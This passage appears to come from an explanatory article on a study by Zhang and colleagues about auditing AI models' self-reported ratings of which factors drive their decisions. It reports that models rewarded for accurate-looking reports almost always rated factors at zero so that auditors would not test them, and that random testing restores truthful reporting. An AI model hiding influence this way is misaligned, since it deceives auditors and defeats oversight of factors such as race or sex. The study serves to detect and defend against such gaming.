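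The study is mainly about how to check such ratings when there isn't time to test every factor. If an auditor tests only the factors that a model rates as important, a model that is rewarded for accurate-looking reports can gain by rating a factor at zero, because nobody will then test that factor. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best strategy under this rule would give a zero rating to 37% of factors, hiding influence that the auditor wanted to know about. When they showed real models the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always gave reports that hid the factors' influence.

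Choosing a tenth of the tests without regard to the ratings was enough to make truthful reporting the best strategy for about 98% of factors. An auditor concerned about race or sex can test those factors every time, whatever rating the model gives them.
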